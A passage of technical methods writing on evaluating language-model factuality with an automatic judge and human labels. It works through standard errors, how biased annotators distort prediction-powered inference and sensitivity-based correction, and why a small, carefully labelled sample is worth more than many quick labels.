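Comparing two models requires a human-labelled sample from each, since a judge can be stricter with one model's style. With 200 labels per model and a standard error of 2.3 points for each score, the standard error of the gap is about 3.3 points. The gap would have to exceed 6 points to be clear.

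### When the human labels are biased

Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so even random annotator mistakes distort the result. Mistakes that lean in one direction can make a good judge look worse than it is.

Suppose 70% of a model's relevant continuations are true, and a perfect judge labels every one correctly. The annotators accept all the true continuations but also a fifth of the false ones, perhaps because these sound confident, so they label 76% true. Prediction-powered inference adds the 6-point difference to the judge's average, which changes the estimate from the correct 70% to 76%.

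The other method produces the same error. The judge appears to recognise only 70 of every 76 "true" continuations, so its sensitivity seems to be 92% instead of 100%. Its specificity is still 100%, so the corrected score is 0.70 / 0.92 = 76%.

The results on confident text suggest that this bias can also differ between models. We cannot detect it from the human and automatic labels alone, because careless annotators and a strict judge could produce the same table of disagreements.

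The labelled sample can be small, however, so researchers can check it carefully. At the six minutes per fact that the doctors needed, two people could each label 200 facts in about 20 hours. They could record their evidence, and a third person could settle disagreements without seeing the judge's labels. For the same money, 200 careful labels would usually be more useful than several thousand made at 15 seconds each, because extra labels reduce random error but not shared bias.
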